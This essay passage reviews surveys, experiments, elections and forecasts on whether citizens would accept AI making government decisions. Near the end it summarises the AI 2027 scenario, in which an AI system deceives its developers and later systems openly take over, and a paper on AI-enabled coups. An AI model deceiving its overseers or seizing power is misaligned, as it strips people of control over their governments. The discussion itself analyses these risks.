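The best-known result in favour of letting machines decide comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by Spain's IE University. The survey asked people how they would feel about replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI algorithm that would use respondents' data "to maximise your interests". In the nine European countries surveyed, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that the survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries and that 69 per cent of British respondents were against.

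The question described an algorithm that would serve the respondent's own interests, which few people would say of their politicians. In the same survey, respondents were told that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked which they would prefer to decide matters in their own lives. Only about a third of Europeans chose AI for a work visa or welfare payments, and a quarter chose it for a mortgage. More of them would give an algorithm seats in parliament than would let one decide their own visa, which suggests frustration with politicians more than confidence in AI. In 2019, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported much lower support for AI making important national decisions, though the question was worded differently.

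An American poll shows a similar effect. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41 per cent of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions, and 49 per cent opposed it. The question began "If AI continues to improve", according to The Washington Times (2025). The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, sponsored the poll and called the results "stunning".

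Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Sixty per cent said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Twenty-seven per cent accepted some role, but only 4 per cent wanted a big one. By contrast, 70 per cent accepted a role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims.

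The Rasmussen poll also asked about letting AI control the world's largest militaries in order to reduce deaths from war, and 40 per cent of voters aged 18 to 24 were in favour. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether the military should use AI to select targets, with no promise of fewer deaths, and 24 per cent of those born between 1997 and 2008 were in favour. Controlling whole armies would give AI far more power than selecting targets, yet it had more support when the question stated a benefit. The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But a government that wanted to hand over decisions to AI would also describe the benefits, so leading questions may predict whether it would succeed better than neutral ones do.

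### Advising and deciding

Three surveys allow a direct comparison of views on AI advice and AI decisions. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analysed answers given in November 2024 by 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults on decisions about individuals. Global Dialogues, an international survey run by the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions to be handled.

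| Survey and decision | AI advises or assists | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues, Britain (average score) | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Pickering and colleagues, Japan (average score) | 2.48 | 2.21 |
| Rutgers, hiring | 34 per cent | Under 10 per cent |
| Rutgers, parole | 26 per cent | Under 10 per cent |
| Collective Intelligence Project, community decisions | 49.7 per cent | 3.7 per cent |

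The gap between support for AI advice and support for AI decisions is small in Japan, and in Britain even advice is unpopular. Almost half of British respondents gave the lowest score to AI that helps MPs, and nearly four in five gave it to AI that decides for them. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI advice but less favourable to AI decisions, so education seems to make people distinguish more sharply between the two.

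Using AI has not yet made Americans trust it more with public matters. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 72 per cent in mid-2026, but the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46 per cent. The parties swapped positions, with confidence falling from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rising from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so people's view of AI may depend partly on who is using it to govern.

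### Trust in chatbots and in politicians

Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37 per cent think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* instead gives the first result as 30 per cent more people trusting their chatbot than trusting their representative. These claims differ, because if 58 per cent trust chatbots and 28 per cent trust politicians, many people may trust both equally. The safer conclusion is only that more people in these samples trust chatbots than trust politicians.

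The samples also lean towards people who are likely to be comfortable with AI. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits online, and two-thirds of those in its ninth round were under 35. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that the share of people who saw AI as the better decision-maker rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025, but the share then levelled off and was 36.6 per cent in the ninth round.

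Low trust in politicians can weaken the norm that humans make the final decision, even among people who aren't enthusiastic about AI. Someone who thinks her representatives are corrupt may see little to lose if a machine takes over their work. But 55 per cent of participants trusted chatbots and only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them, so a minister who openly followed one company's model might lose the benefit of people's trust in chatbots.

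### Whether better results buy acceptance

In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives as wanted it to make community decisions for them. Most people therefore do not consider better decisions a sufficient reason to let AI decide. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, because most preferred to decide themselves. Among the few who would delegate, nearly a third chose AI. Citizens can't vote on every clause of a budget, so this smaller group may better indicate how people would choose between a minister and an AI.

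Even when the survey asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, an objection that greater accuracy does not address.

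People want a human involved even where there is an agreed measure of success. Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, 14 per cent on a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. Most presumably expect the human to catch some of the AI's errors, though in many experiments adding a person to a better machine has made the results worse. If that is their reason, they might change their minds on learning that the human's involvement was causing deaths, but the poll didn't test this.

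In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult US citizens, 47 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 per cent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

Survey experiments can test these preferences more carefully by varying how a decision is described to different people. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave each of 572 people one of three accounts of how the EU sets its budget: politicians decide, an AI system decides, or the two decide together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated decisions by politicians, the existing arrangement, as the most democratic, but they rated joint decisions just as highly on the fairness of the process and the quality of the policy.

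The experiment varied who decided but not how well the decision turned out, so it can't show how much better results would matter to people. It suggests that adding politicians to an AI system restores most of the legitimacy lost by removing them. In the earlier game between two states, a minister's signature likewise made it easier for a government to follow the machine. But people in the experiment probably imagined politicians who made some of the decisions, and they might have seen the system as less legitimate if the politicians only signed.

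*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies of British respondents. They wanted AI to carry considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it in an advisory role. They accepted AI more readily for less ideological decisions, which fits the earlier contrast between missile interception and a budget.

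In a British experiment published in 2023, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues described AI systems for processing visas and parking permits, and varied features such as accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and the amount of human involvement. Greater accuracy and an appeals process raised acceptance, as did more human involvement in most cases. But for parking permits, people preferred officials to have limited discretion. Human involvement did little to make up for an inaccurate system.

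Better results therefore seem to increase acceptance of AI substantially for routine administration but much less for laws and punishments. Even with the figure at 65.8 per cent, about a third of people might let a more accurate AI make common rules, and they could matter a great deal in a close election. None of these studies told people that a rival country was already following AI advice and gaining a visible advantage. Their answers might change if refusing AI had obvious disadvantages, or they might become more attached to human decision-making if a rival's system frightened them.

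### What voters have done

People who say they dislike AI in politics do not always vote accordingly. In May 2026, Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 44.7 per cent of American adults would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write its materials, while 11 per cent would be more likely. Respondents did not have to weigh this against their preferred party or policies.

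Candidates who offered to let AI guide their decisions have done badly. Michihito Matsuda promised AI-led government when he ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018. He came third of three with about 4,000 votes, or 9 per cent. In Britain's 2024 general election, Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", offering to vote in Parliament for policies that an AI system had developed from conversations with voters. He came last with 179 votes. Victor Miller won 3 per cent in Cheyenne. Promising to follow an AI was not enough to win, but these men were outsiders who would probably have lost on any platform, so the results don't measure how many votes the promise lost them.

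Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who used AI to consult voters, did better. When he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he used it to answer voters' questions and collect their suggestions, and he won about 155,000 votes. A year later his new party, Team Mirai, won about 1.5 million votes and a seat in the upper house. The difference matches the surveys, though Anno was also a more serious candidate with a fuller programme.

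Californians voted on a form of algorithmic advice in November 2020. Proposition 25 would have replaced cash bail with assessments of how likely a defendant was to reoffend or miss court, usually produced by a statistical tool. Courts would have released most low-risk defendants and kept the power to detain others. About 56 per cent of voters rejected the proposition. Some civil rights groups opposed the tools as biased, but the bail industry, which stood to lose its business, paid for much of the opposing campaign. The vote shows that a coalition can defeat such a system, but not how many people objected to the algorithm.

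Public anger can also stop a system without changing who governs. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over wrongful accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats again two months later. England's pupils forced ministers to abandon the exam algorithm in four days. In both cases the victims knew they had been harmed, but people are less likely to know this when the harm comes from a minister who has stopped questioning good advice.

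### Whether people would notice

*AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. The survey indicates that AI is starting to shape how they form opinions. Voters can see who signs a law but not how the people who wrote it reached their views. The final document need not mention AI's influence, and some officials may not be able to say how large it is.

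Public resistance is therefore a good defence against a law that openly makes AI the decision-maker, but probably a weak one against gradual delegation. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says people accept "a role for AI, just not letting it make the final call". A minister who approves every AI recommendation within two minutes still appears to respect that limit, and a ministry that delegates in small steps can describe each step to voters as assistance.

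Disclosure might help people notice when officials approve AI advice without scrutiny. About three-quarters of Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted employers, companies and schools to say when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them. But a "prepared with AI" label would soon appear on nearly every government document, and it wouldn't distinguish a minister who spent a day questioning the advice from one who signed at once. To show that difference, the label would have to give the time spent on the decision or the options the minister rejected.

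To test whether the public cares about effective authorship, researchers could describe the same policy, with the same good result, to all respondents. They could tell half that the minister studied the options and changed part of the AI's recommendation, and the other half that she approved it unread. If both halves found the decision equally legitimate, a government would lose little public support by having ministers sign recommendations they hadn't read. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a bad result, since voters may start to care about how a minister decided only after something has gone wrong.

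### What the forecasts assume

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of governments losing control. An American company automates its own AI research, then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and officials come to depend on later systems long before those systems openly take over, because their advice is so useful and rivalry with China makes any delay look dangerous. In the other ending the committee slows down and builds systems it can trust, but its members still rely heavily on AI advice.

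Both endings depend on leaders deferring to an adviser that keeps being right. The scenario makes this plausible but includes no estimate of how likely it is. Later updates to it mainly revise when AI is expected to be able to automate coding and research. Moving those dates by two years changes how long governments have to prepare, but not whether a president would follow advice she can't check.

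Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from almost the opposite assumption. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that obeys a small group too well. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs, and the new ruler would still make the final decisions. The danger comes mostly from AI that carries out orders, though better strategic advice that only the plotters had would also help them.

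Another Forethought paper, Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), argues that the US government may adopt AI too slowly and then have to rush. If she is right, many ministries' caution today is poor evidence that humans will keep the final say. Officials with little practice in judging AI advice would suddenly have to rely on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. In the fastest of the survey's three scenarios, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In early results from 2025, the average expert expected about a quarter of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had matched this scenario. Metaculus has a long-running question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a long conversation test with expert judges, answer exam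 questions, write code and assemble a model car, but no government has to use it.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. Much of a minister's advantage over a machine is of that kind, so such forecasts are a limited guide to whether governments will keep humans as final decision-makers.

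None of these forecasts gives a probability that governments will stop making their own final decisions. Estimating that from a capability forecast requires multiplying it by the chance that governments would defer to AI once the capability exists. For example, if there were a 70 per cent chance that AI will give superior advice on major matters of state by 2035, the overall chance would be 14 per cent if governments were 20 per cent likely to defer, and 56 per cent if they were 80 per cent likely to. Raising the capability estimate from 70 to 90 per cent would add only 4 points in the first case and 16 in the second. The overall chance therefore depends mostly on how likely governments are to defer, which capability forecasts don't estimate.

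Forecasters could ask about the missing number directly. The question "Will any national law make an AI system's output the final decision on a budget before 2036?" has a clear answer, and most people would probably put the chance very low. A question about effective authorship is harder to settle, because someone would have to define how much an official must read and refuse to count as deciding, and a government would have to release the records. Forecasting sites prefer questions with answers anyone can check, so they are likely to produce good estimates of whether humans will keep signing decisions, but very few of whether those humans will still be the ones making them.
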